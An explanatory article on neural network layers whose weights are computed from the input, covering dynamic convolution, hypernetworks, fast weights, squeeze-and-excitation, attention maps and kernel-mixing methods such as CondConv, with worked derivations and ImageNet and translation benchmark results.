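# Dynamic convolution and other neural network layers whose weights are computed from the input

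## How a network can compute some of its weights from its input

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Most networks have static weights, which stay fixed after training, so the network applies the same weights to a photograph of a dog and a photograph of an empty street.

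Some layers contain a small extra network, the weight generator, which takes the current input and computes some of the weights that the layer applies to it, called generated weights. Dynamic convolution produces the filters of image-processing networks this way, and related mechanisms appear in recurrent networks and in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Papers also call the weight generator a hypernetwork, a router or an attention module, depending on their research tradition.

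### Linear layers and convolutions

The simplest layer is the linear layer. Its input is a list of numbers $x$, and each output is a weighted sum of all of them. With the weights in a matrix $W$, one row per output, the layer computes $y = Wx$. Most layers also add a constant to each output, the bias, and then apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without an activation function between them, two linear layers in a row, $W_2(W_1x)$, are equivalent to a single linear layer with the matrix $W_2W_1$.

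A linear layer doesn't use the layout of an image. It also needs many weights, 256 per output for a 16 × 16 image according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A convolution uses a small array of weights, the kernel, which might measure 3 × 3. The layer places the kernel over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine weights by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products to get one output. It then moves the kernel by one pixel and repeats this. The same nine weights work for an image of any size. Because the layer applies the same kernel at every position, shifting the image by two pixels shifts the output by two pixels, which is called translation equivariance.

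A colour image is a stack of three arrays, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Layers inside a network also have channels, often hundreds. A convolution has a small kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so one that goes from two channels to three with 3 × 3 kernels has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. The whole set of weights is often called a kernel too. The stack of channels that a layer outputs is called a feature map, although *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) uses that term for each individual channel.

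A convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication, and Dumoulin and Visin give an example. A 3 × 3 kernel fits onto a 4 × 4 input in four places, so the output has four numbers. If the input is unrolled into a list of 16 numbers, the convolution becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same nine kernel weights, in different columns, and seven zeros. An ordinary linear layer of that size would have 64 independent weights. Both layers compute $y = Wx$, but in a convolution many entries of $W$ are zero and the rest repeat.

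### Letting the input set the weights

The static layer and the input-conditioned layer differ by one symbol:

$$y = Wx \qquad\qquad y = W(x)\,x$$

In the equation on the right, $W(x)$ is a function that returns a matrix. The weight generator computes this function using its own weights, which are static. In *Dynamic Filter Networks*, De Brabandere, Jia and colleagues (2016) distinguish "model parameters", which are the same for all samples and change only during training, from "dynamically generated parameters", which are specific to each sample. Nothing stored in the network changes after training, so the network does not keep learning while in use, and the same $x$ always gives the same $W(x)$.

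Ordinary gradient descent can train such a network. It calculates how a tiny change in each stored weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. As long as the generator is differentiable, this calculation includes the generator's own stored weights, which affect the error through the weights they generate.

Computing the weights from the input changes the kind of function a single layer can compute. Doubling the input of a static linear layer without a bias doubles its output, but this need not be true of an input-conditioned layer. For example, if the input is a single number $x$ and the generator is $w(x) = x$, the layer computes $w(x)\,x = x^2$.

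The generator's input is called the conditioning signal, and it need not include all of $x$. For images, it is often the result of global average pooling, which replaces each channel of a feature map with its mean over all positions, so 64 channels of any height and width become 64 numbers. The signal $z$ can also come from a source other than $x$, in which case the layer computes $y = W(z)\,x$. In the simplest demonstration by De Brabandere and colleagues, the generator takes only an angle and returns the 81 weights of a 9 × 9 filter for that orientation. The layer then slides this filter over an image.

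A generator that outputs every weight separately becomes large when the layer is large. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Convolution*, instead store $K$ complete kernels and let the generator decide only how to blend them:

$$W(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, W_k$$

The stored $W_k$ are candidate kernels (some papers call them experts), and the numbers $\pi_k(x)$ are mixing weights. Chen and colleagues require the mixing weights to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Broadly, dynamic convolution is any convolution whose kernel depends on the input, but most papers that use the term mean one whose kernel is a weighted sum like this.

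Dynamic convolution filters locally, since the blended kernel covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. But when the conditioning signal is an average over the whole image, the kernel's values depend on every pixel, so a change in one corner can alter the output in the opposite one. *Beyond Convolution* (Cammarasana, 2026), a taxonomy of alternatives to standard convolution, describes dynamic convolution as preserving the local structure of the convolution, which is true of the filtering step.

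### One layer that computes XOR

An appendix to the paper by Chen and colleagues has an example small enough to check by hand. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The layer has two candidate linear maps, $1 - x_1$ and $x_1$. Its generator reads $x_2$ and gives the map $1 - x_1$ the mixing weight $x_2$, and the map $x_1$ the mixing weight $1 - x_2$. The output is

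$$y = x_2(1 - x_1) + (1 - x_2)\,x_1$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Mixing weight of $1 - x_1$ | Mixing weight of $x_1$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. Collecting terms gives $y = (1 - 2x_2)\,x_1 + x_2$, where $1 - 2x_2$ is the generated weight on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the bias. When $x_2$ changes from 0 to 1, the weight changes from $+1$ to $-1$ and the bias from 0 to 1.

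No single static linear layer can do this. Such a layer computes $f(x_1, x_2) = ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ for some constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. Add up its outputs on the two inputs where XOR is 0:

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = a + b + 2c$$

Then add up its outputs on the two inputs where XOR is 1:

$$f(0,1) + f(1,0) = a + b + 2c$$

The sums are equal whatever the constants are, but for XOR they must be 0 and 2. Adding an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, after the layer does not help. It could give the right answers only if the layer's outputs for both inputs whose answer is 1 were already larger than its outputs for both inputs whose answer is 0, and then the sums could not be equal.

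The layer can compute XOR because $x_2$ controls the mixing weights, which puts the product $x_1x_2$ into the output. If the mixing weights were fixed at one half each, the same two candidate maps would give $\tfrac12(1 - x_1) + \tfrac12 x_1$, which is one half for every input.

Chen and colleagues compare the example with a well-known solution that uses two static layers, $y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and also gets all four rows right. Generating the weights saves a layer, but the saving is smaller than it looks because the count leaves out the generator, which does part of the computation. The example shows that one input-conditioned layer can represent something that one static layer cannot. Because the mixing weights are chosen by hand, it does not show whether training would find such a solution in a network of realistic size.

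### Changing the weights or changing the structure

Besides generating weights, a network can adapt to each input by changing which of its parts run. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of both approaches, describes two common ways to vary a network's depth. With early exiting, the network has extra classifiers partway along, and it stops processing an input once one of them classifies it with confidence. With layer skipping, a gate $g(x)$ outputs 0 or 1 for each block of layers $F$, and the block's output is $g(x)F(x) + x$. When the gate outputs 0, the input passes through unchanged and the network never computes $F(x)$. All the weights in these designs can be static, since the input only determines which of them the network uses.

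According to Han and colleagues, designers change a network's structure mainly to save computation on easy inputs, and change its weights to get more varied behaviour with little extra computation. A network like the one Chen and colleagues built runs every layer for every image, so an easy image takes as much computation as a hard one.

The line blurs in a mixture of experts, a layer with several parallel branches whose outputs it adds up using input-dependent weights. If the gate sets most of those weights to exactly zero and the network skips the corresponding branches, the structure has changed. If every branch runs and each is purely linear, then

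$$\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,(W_k x) = \Big(\sum_k \pi_k(x)\, W_k\Big)x$$

and mixing the outputs gives the same result as mixing the weights first and applying them once. The equality generally fails as soon as the branches contain activation functions, as the experts in large language models do.

### From fast weights to hypernetworks

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea of connections that change while a network runs to Christoph von der Malsburg, who in 1981 multiplied slowly changing weights by fast ones, and to Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, who in 1987 added the two together. Neither proposal included a way to learn how the fast weights should change. Schmidhuber (1991) introduced one in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*. At every time step a slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of a second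 network, which produces the answer, and gradient descent trains only the slow network. The slow network can have one output for each weight of the second. It can also use fewer outputs, one for each unit at either end of a connection, and the weight change is then the product of the two. His tests were tiny. In one of them the second network had three weights and had to switch its output on when event B occurred for the first time since event A, however long the gap. The system solved this within 300 time steps using one output per weight, and within 800 using products. His 1992 follow-up paper, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, replaced the term "dynamic links" with "fast weights". According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to change fast weights. Schmidhuber co-wrote that paper, but researchers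 at Google also credited him when they took up the idea in 2016. Unlike the weights in $y = W(x)\,x$, fast weights persist from step to step, so they act as a memory, and the same input can be processed with different weights depending on what came before it.

In 2016 two groups applied the idea to the larger networks of the time. De Brabandere and colleagues generated filters for images and video. They cited an earlier "dynamic convolution layer" that Klein and colleagues had built for short-range weather prediction, so the name is older than the design with mixed kernels. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *Hypernetworks*, introduced the word "hypernetwork" for a network that generates another's weights. One of their two designs, for image recognition, falls outside $y = W(x)\,x$ because its hypernetwork takes a learned description of each layer as input, not the image. Every image therefore gets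 the same weights, and the benefit is that the network has fewer weights to store. Their other design, for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, does compute weights from the input. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) still uses the word broadly, for a network that turns some conditioning input $z$ into the parameters of another network, where $z$ may or may not be related to the example that the other network is processing.

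### Attention maps

The self-attention layer of a transformer also computes weights from its input and applies them across the positions of a sequence. In Irie and Gershman's description, three static matrices turn each element $x_t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer multiplies the query by each key up to position $t$, which gives one score per position. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{t,\tau}$ that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values, $y_t = \sum_\tau \alpha_{t,\tau}\, v_\tau$. The table of all the $\alpha_{t,\tau}$ is called an attention map. A layer with static weights would instead take a fixed share of its output, say 30%, from the previous word in every sentence. Authors also use "attention" more loosely for any input-dependent weights over positions, channels or kernels, as Chen and colleagues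 do for their mixing weights.

Self-attention turns out to be a close relative of fast weights. Leave out the softmax, collect the keys and values up to step $t$ as the columns of matrices $K_t$ and $V_t$, and move the brackets:

$$y_t = V_t\,(K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Each step adds the product of two generated vectors to a weight matrix. This is Schmidhuber's product rule, except that he also used a squashing function to keep the weights between 0 and 1. The equivalence is exact only without the softmax. Linear transformers replace the softmax so that this regrouping works, but Irie and Gershman report that these models perform well below ordinary transformers. Several newer sequence models narrow the gap by changing the update. Mamba2, for instance, shrinks the old matrix by an input-dependent factor before adding the new product.

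### Small changes to the input

A perturbation is a small change to a network's input, either random, like camera noise, or chosen to cause an error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make the network give a wrong output.

A perturbation to the input of an input-conditioned layer can change the data that the layer filters, as in a static layer (the convolution route), or the weights that it filters with (the generator route). In the XOR layer, $x_1$ is used only as data and $x_2$ only to generate the weights, so each affects the output by a single route. In a typical dynamic convolution, the same pixels affect the output by both routes.

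The generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input, limits how much the generated weights can change. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues point out that a generator with a bounded constant cannot produce very different networks from nearly identical conditioning signals. A generator made of linear layers and ReLUs always has such a bound, but the bound may be too large to prevent this in practice unless the generator's design or training keeps it small.

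## Choosing what the input controls and what the weight generator reads

The designer of an input-conditioned layer must decide which numbers the weight generator outputs and what it reads. These decisions are largely separate. For example, a generator can compute either four mixing weights or half a million kernel weights from the same average over an image.

### From channel scales to whole kernels

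One cheap option is to generate a single number per channel. Hu, Shen and Sun did this in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). Their block starts with global average pooling over the $n$ positions $p$ (the "squeeze"). A small generator then turns the list of means into a list of scales (the "excitation"), and the block multiplies each channel $u_c$ by its own scale:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} u_c(p), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde u_c = s_c\,u_c$$

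The matrix $W_1$ shrinks the list from $C$ numbers to $C/r$, and $W_2$ expands it back to $C$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps each number separately to a value between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues wanted the block to be able to emphasise several channels at once, which would be harder if the scales had to add up to 1. With 256 channels and $r = 16$, the generator stores 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) also considers an even smaller generator, which slides a short one-dimensional convolution along the list of means, so each scale depends only on a few neighbouring channels.

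Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2018 for visual reasoning, generates a shift as well as a scale: $\tilde u_c = \gamma_c u_c + \beta_c$. The scale $\gamma_c$ is not passed through a sigmoid, so the layer can amplify a channel or reverse its sign.

Other designs generate complete kernels, attention maps or weights for mixing stored kernels. The table shows how many numbers each design generates for a layer with $C = 256$ input and output channels, 3 × 3 kernels, $K = 4$ candidate kernels and a 14 × 14 feature map ($n = 196$ positions).

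| Generated quantity | What the layer computes | Numbers per input | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | $\big(\sum_k \pi_k W_k\big) * x$ | $K$ | 4 |
| Channel scales | $s_c u_c$ | $C$ | 256 |
| Scales and shifts (FiLM) | $\gamma_c u_c + \beta_c$ | $2C$ | 512 |
| Attention map, per head | $A V$ | $n^2$ | 38,416 |
| Whole kernel | $W(x) * x$ | $C \cdot C \cdot 3 \cdot 3$ | 589,824 |

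These counts are a poor guide to how much the layer's behaviour can vary. Four mixing weights change all 589,824 kernel weights, but the result is always a blend of the same four kernels. The generator can set 256 channel scales separately, but none of them can change the pattern a filter responds to. Of these counts, only the attention map's grows with the size of the input. A 224 × 224 image cut into 2 × 2 pixel patches has 12,544 positions, so one map for it has about 157 million entries.

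### Scaling a channel is the same as scaling a filter

Squeeze-and-excitation appears to act on the feature map and to leave the weights alone. But a convolution produces output channel $c$ with its own filter $W_c$, and multiplying the output by a number has the same effect as multiplying the filter by it:

$$s_c\,(W_c * x) = (s_c W_c) * x$$

This holds because each output is a sum of weights times inputs. If a filter has weights 2 and −1 and the inputs beneath it are 3 and 4, the output is 2, and scaling it by one half gives 1. Halving the weights to 1 and −0.5 also gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the convolution has a bias, the scale must multiply the bias too. A ReLU between the convolution and the scaling makes no difference, since the sigmoid's scales are always positive. Scaling an *input* channel is equivalent to scaling the weights that apply to that channel in every filter.

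A convolution followed by squeeze-and-excitation is equivalent to a convolution with a generated kernel, where the input changes only the scale of each filter. The one practical difference is that the usual block pools the convolution's output, whereas a generator that scales the kernel before the convolution runs must use the layer's input, because the output doesn't exist yet.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this link in *WeightNet* to put squeeze-and-excitation and kernel mixing into one family. Both compute a short vector $\alpha$ from pooled features and expand it linearly into a full kernel. When a layer mixes $m$ candidate kernels, every kernel weight depends on all $m$ entries of $\alpha$, so the layer stores $m$ complete kernels. In squeeze-and-excitation, entry $c$ affects only filter $c$, so one stored kernel is enough.

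WeightNet covers the cases in between. Its vector has $M \times C$ entries. It divides both the entries and the kernel weights into $G \times C$ groups and connects them only within a group. Each kernel weight then depends on $M/G$ entries, and the expansion stores $M/G$ times as many weights as a static kernel. With $M = G = 2$, the generator scales the two halves of every filter separately, and the expansion stores the same number of weights as a static kernel.

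Ma and colleagues trained these designs on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network misclassified, with its number of stored parameters in brackets. CondConv is an early kernel-mixing layer, and ShuffleNetV2 is a family of small networks.

| Base network | Static | Squeeze-and-excitation | CondConv | WeightNet |
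|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 0.5× | 39.7 (1.4M) | 37.5 (1.4M) | 37.3 (1.5M) | 36.7 (1.5M) |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.5× | 27.4 (3.5M) | 26.4 (3.9M) | 26.3 (5.2M) | 25.6 (3.9M) |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 (25.5M) | 22.8 (26.7M) | 23.4 (72.4M) | 22.5 (31.1M) |

On ResNet-50, the largest network, squeeze-and-excitation's plain channel scales beat kernel mixing with little more than a third of the parameters. WeightNet did best throughout, though it led squeeze-and-excitation by only 0.3 points on this network. On the smallest network, giving the generator finer control by raising $G$ from 1 to 4, with $M/G$ fixed at 1, cut the error from 37.2% to 36.4%. Using generated kernels only in the last of that network's three stages gave an error of 36.4%, while using them only in the first gave 39.1%, barely better than static weights.

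### Attention maps as generated weights

Channel scales and kernels treat all positions of a feature map alike. Self-attention instead generates the weights that combine positions. In matrix form, with the $n$ elements of the input as the rows of $X$, one attention head computes

$$Y = A(X)\,V, \qquad A(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V$$

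where $d$ is the number of channels per head. Take any one channel of $V$, which is a list of $n$ numbers. The head multiplies that list by the $n \times n$ matrix $A(X)$, so this is the linear layer $y = W(x)\,x$ again, applied across positions. Once the map is fixed, everything that remains is linear in $X$.

*Linear-Time Global Visual Modeling without Explicit Attention* (He, Han and Huang, 2026) divides the same formula differently. For a single query $q_i$, the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(q_i K^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$, which has the form of a network with two linear layers and softmax as its activation function. The generated weights are $K^\top$ and $V$, and the hidden layer has one unit per position. This gives $2nd$ generated numbers (25,088 for 196 positions and 64 channels) instead of $n^2$. In this view, the computation in attention grows with the square of the input's length because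 a longer input has more queries and each query passes through a wider network.

In ordinary attention, the score for positions $i$ and $j$ comes from comparing their contents. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, tested whether the comparison is necessary. Their Dense Synthesizer feeds each element $x_i$ alone into a small network with two layers, which outputs one score for every position in the sequence:

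$$B_i = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x_i), \qquad Y = \mathrm{softmax}(B)\,V$$

Row $i$ of the map can depend on the word at position $i$ but not on the words from which that position takes information. The layer can learn that a certain word should take most of its information from position 5, but it can't search for a matching word at any position. The output layer also needs a fixed maximum length, since it has one output per position. In the Random Synthesizer, the map is a matrix of static weights.

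On English–German translation, the static map scored 27.27 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, surprisingly close to an ordinary transformer's 27.67. A random map that Tay and colleagues never trained still reached 23.89. In language modelling, the static map's perplexity (lower is better) was 40.6, against the transformer's 38.2. On news summarisation, the transformer scored 35.8 on the overlap measure Rouge-L, ahead of the Dense Synthesizer at 33.7 and the Random Synthesizer at 33.1. Adding the comparison back to the Dense Synthesizer raised its score to 36.0. On a dialogue task, the Dense Synthesizer beat the transformer by 15.2 to 13.4. How much a model gains from comparing positions evidently depends on the task.

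Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Spatial Attention Mechanisms in Deep Networks*, had already taken the scores apart. They used a form of attention whose score is the sum of four terms. For an output position (the query) and a position it draws from (the key), the terms depend on:

- the contents of both positions, which is the comparison
- the query's content and the distance between the positions
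- the key's content alone
- the distance alone.

The second term resembles the Dense Synthesizer but uses relative positions instead of absolute ones. The last term is static. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with all 16 on/off combinations of the terms. The results below are for self-attention in object detection, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of a street scene) and English–German translation. Higher is better in each column.

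| Terms switched on | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-attention | 36.4 | 71.9 | 20.9 |
| Query content with distance | 38.6 | 76.3 | 27.4 |
| Query content with distance, key content | 38.8 | 76.6 | 27.6 |
| All except the comparison | 38.8 | 76.6 | 27.6 |
| All four | 38.8 | 76.7 | 27.7 |

Removing the comparison lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, and in the segmentation network it cut computation by about a quarter. But removing it noticeably lowered accuracy in encoder–decoder attention, which a translation model uses to look up words of the source sentence while it writes the target sentence. There, the comparison alone did almost as well as all four terms. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the need to align source words with target words, which requires looking at both.

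This study doesn't show that modern language models could do without comparisons. Its image networks already had convolutions to combine nearby positions, and the sentences it translated were typically a few dozen words long. Finding one relevant fact in a long document is closer to the alignment problem.

The study also compared the second term, which uses query content and relative position, with deformable convolution, in which the input controls where a kernel samples the feature map and the kernel's weights stay static. Combining deformable convolution with the key-content term gave 40.8 mAP in detection, two points above full attention, with about a fifth less computation. Query content and relative position were more useful for moving the sampling points than for setting attention weights.

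### What an average over the image leaves out

Squeeze-and-excitation, WeightNet and most kernel-mixing layers use global average pooling to produce the conditioning signal. Pooling takes almost no computation, but it discards the spatial arrangement of each channel's values. If half of a channel's values are 1 and the rest are 0, the mean is 0.5 whether the ones fill the left half of the image or form a checkerboard. Channels deep in a network often respond to particular local patterns, so their means still indicate how much of each pattern the image contains, but not where it appears.

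Small changes to the pooling can matter. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) replaces the mean with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which gives large values more influence. This improved squeeze-and-excitation blocks, but only in networks that used ordinary averaging before their final classifier. When the final pooling also used the new operator, adding the blocks typically brought no gain. Ma and colleagues varied how often WeightNet recomputes its pooled signal. The error was 35.0% when every layer pooled anew, 35.5% when the layers in each block shared one signal, and 37.0% when a whole stage shared one. Sharing across a stage therefore hurt accuracy more than most of the design changes above improved it.

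He and colleagues tested the objection to pooling more directly. They started from a static convolutional network with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet and added a generated update to some of its stored weights, $W(x) = W_0 + \Delta W(x)$. In one set of experiments, they updated the weights of depthwise convolutions, which have a single 3 × 3 filter per channel. Generating the update from a global average raised accuracy to 74.1%. They then divided the feature map into a 3 × 3 grid, matching the shape of the kernel, and averaged within each cell, so the generator received nine means per channel. Accuracy rose to 74.6%. This network had 6.2 million parameters, compared with 7.9 million for the globally pooled version, so a larger generator can't explain the improvement. The globally pooled version had already gained 0.8 of the 1.3 points. They report one accuracy per design, and repeated runs would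 make the half-point difference more convincing.

In their experiments with linear layers, a global average gave 74.7%, while a generator that used the matrix $X^\top X$ reached 75.8%, or 76.2% when they first shrank the feature map. Each entry of $X^\top X$ multiplies two channels at every position and adds up the products, so it measures how strongly the channels are active in the same places. Rearranging the positions leaves $X^\top X$ unchanged, just as it leaves the mean unchanged, so the generator did better without any information about spatial layout. At least for these layers, the problem with global averaging seems to be that it discards too much information in general, not only spatial layout.

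Even with a richer signal, the resulting model, WeightFormer, uses generated weights in only every third block. Training diverged when 17 blocks used them.

### Edge maps and register tokens

The case for spatial detail is strongest when the output has to be precise. In *SGDC*, Shi, Zhu and Swamy (2026) segment medical images, which requires tracing the outline of a skin lesion or a cell nucleus. They argue that averaging blurs the boundaries that the generated kernels are supposed to sharpen. They also argue that ordinary features are a poor signal even without averaging, because training for recognition makes them smooth within each object.

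Their network therefore has a separate branch that applies a Sobel filter, a fixed edge detector, to early and late features. An additional objective trains this branch to predict the true boundaries. The generator adds the branch's output to the features and produces a 7 × 7 kernel for each position, without pooling. The table shows results on the skin-lesion dataset ISIC 2018. Dice measures the predicted region's overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 100. HD95 measures how far the predicted boundary lies from the correct one, ignoring the worst 5% of points, so lower is better.

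| Version | Dice | HD95 |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 89.57 | 32.63 |
| Edge information added to the features, no generated kernels | 90.39 | 18.58 |
| Edge information with ContMix, a dynamic convolution that pools | 90.95 | 24.21 |
| SGDC, kernels generated from ordinary features | 90.52 | 21.34 |
| SGDC, no training on boundaries | 90.37 | 23.51 |
| Full SGDC | 91.41 | 16.09 |

Shi and colleagues attribute ContMix's worse boundaries to its pooling. But replacing ContMix with SGDC changes the whole module, so the difference between those rows does not isolate the effect of pooling. A more informative comparison is with the version that generates kernels from ordinary features, which doesn't pool either but still has a boundary error 5 points above that of the full model. Most of the improvement over the base network also appears in the second row, before the network generates any kernels.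 The signal's content seems to matter at least as much here as whether the network averages it. The choice of edge detector also had a large effect, since replacing the Sobel filter with a learned convolution lowered Dice to 89.85.

*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) instead conditions its operator, HyenaND, on several register tokens. These are extra elements added to the input, with learned starting values and no image content of their own. The network processes them together with the image at every layer, so they can learn to collect useful information. Each HyenaND layer uses a weighted average of the registers as its conditioning signal.

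The layer uses this signal to produce a kernel that can span the entire image. A small network takes a coordinate and returns the kernel's value there, and FiLM scales and shifts that network's hidden units according to the signal, so a few hundred or a few thousand generated numbers can reshape a kernel of any size. Training starts with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, so all images get the same kernel at first.

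With 16 × 16 patches, a HyenaND network classified 81.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.8% for the same network with attention. With 2 × 2 patches, HyenaND scored 84.0% and attention scored 85.3%, but attention needed more than five times as much arithmetic. The paper rejects global average pooling as too crude for choosing kernels but reports no comparison between pooling and registers. The scores are therefore evidence for the operator as a whole, but they don't show that registers are a better conditioning signal than pooling.

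Registers still yield a single signal per image, as pooling does, so the layer applies the same kernel at every position and can use the fast Fourier transform, which makes convolution with very large kernels practical. A signal that varied by position, like the one in SGDC, would require a separate kernel at each position, so the layer could not use this method.

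## Building and training a layer that mixes several kernels

A layer that mixes stored kernels needs to generate only a few numbers per image, but it has to learn the kernels and the generator that computes their mixing weights at the same time. Two groups developed methods for this in parallel. *CondConv* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2019) mixed eight kernels per layer in its main experiments, and Chen and colleagues mixed four. The two groups also computed the mixing weights differently, which had a large effect on training.

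### From a feature map to a mixed kernel

Suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 × 3 kernels and $K = 4$ candidate kernels. Each candidate has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. For every image, the version by Chen and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Global average pooling reduces the feature map to 64 means.
2. A small linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, turns the 64 means into 16 numbers, which pass through a ReLU.
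3. Another fully connected layer turns the 16 numbers into four scores, $z_1$ to $z_4$.
4. A softmax turns the scores into four positive mixing weights that sum to 1.
5. The layer multiplies each candidate kernel by its mixing weight and adds up the four results. It blends the four biases with the same mixing weights.
6. The layer slides the blended kernel over the feature map.

A static convolution performs only the last step. In both cases, batch normalisation (which rescales each channel using statistics from many images) and an activation function usually follow.

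The generator in this example has 64 × 16 + 16 × 4 = 1,088 weights, excluding biases, and the four candidate kernels have 147,456, so nearly all the extra storage goes to the candidates.

CondConv's generator is simpler, with a single fully connected layer after the pooling. It uses a sigmoid instead of the softmax, so the mixing weights don't have to sum to 1. Yang and colleagues also let neighbouring layers in the same block share one set of mixing weights.

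As Cammarasana notes, a layer of this kind keeps the translation equivariance of ordinary convolution. Shifting the contents of an image doesn't change the channel means, as long as nothing enters or leaves at the edges, so the generator returns the same kernel and the output shifts with the input.

### One convolution does the work of K

For linear layers, blending the outputs gives the same result as blending the weights. The same is true of convolutions, so a network could also run all $K$ of them and blend what they produce. To see why, write out one output of a convolution, for output channel $o$ at position $p$. It is a sum over input channels $c$ and over offsets $\delta$ within the kernel:

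$$(W * x)_o(p) = \sum_{c,\delta} W_{o,c,\delta}\; x_c(p+\delta)$$

Now replace $W$ with the mixture and change the order of the sums:

$$\sum_{c,\delta}\Big(\sum_k \pi_k W_{k,o,c,\delta}\Big)x_c(p+\delta) \;=\; \sum_k \pi_k \sum_{c,\delta} W_{k,o,c,\delta}\;x_c(p+\delta) \;=\; \sum_k \pi_k\,(W_k * x)_o(p)$$

The mixing weight $\pi_k$ can move outside the inner sum because it is the same for every channel and offset.

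For example, a layer might mix the one-dimensional kernels (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1) with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and apply them to the inputs (5, 2, 1). Applied separately, the kernels give 4 and 8, which mix to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Mixing the kernels first gives the single kernel (1, 0.25, −0.5), which produces the same output, 5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.

Yang and colleagues describe CondConv as a mixture of experts in which every expert is a convolution. Running the experts separately would take $K$ convolutions, while CondConv needs only one, plus a little computation to blend the kernels. Because the kernels are blended first, the experts can't have their own activation functions. If the generator returned the same mixing weights for every image, the layer could do no more than a static convolution.

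The equivalence is also useful during training. Training software normally applies one kernel to a whole batch of images, but this layer needs a different kernel for each image. With up to four kernels, Yang and colleagues found it faster to run every candidate convolution on the whole batch and blend the outputs. With more kernels, it was faster to blend the kernels and process the images one by one. After training, they could blend the kernels first in either case, which takes less computation.

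Another way around the problem is a grouped convolution, which splits the channels into groups and filters each group with its own kernel. The software stacks a batch of $B$ images with $C$ channels each into one image with $B \times C$ channels and treats each original image as a group. *Adaptive Convolution for CNN-based Speech Enhancement Models* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) credits this method to Chen and colleagues and extends it to sound, where every short stretch of a recording gets its own kernel.

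### The accuracy gains of 2019 and 2020

Both groups tested their layers on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly. MobileNets are small networks designed for phones, and a half-width version has half as many channels in each layer.

| Network | Study | Kernels | Static | Mixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Yang and colleagues | 8 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
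| MobileNetV2 | Yang and colleagues | 8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 3.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yang and colleagues | 8 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 8 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 72.0 | 75.2 | 3.2 |
| MobileNetV2, half width | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 4.5 |
| MobileNetV2, 0.35 width | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-10 | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 4.2 |
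| ResNet-18 | Chen and colleagues | 4 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 2.3 |

Within each family, smaller networks gained more. Chen and colleagues explain that thin and shallow networks have too little capacity to fit the training images well, so extra kernels help them most. Yang and colleagues retrained their static networks with the same settings and choice of regularisation as the CondConv versions. Their static ResNet-50 reached 77.7%, against a published figure of 76.4%, so comparing the CondConv version with the published figure would have more than doubled its apparent gain.

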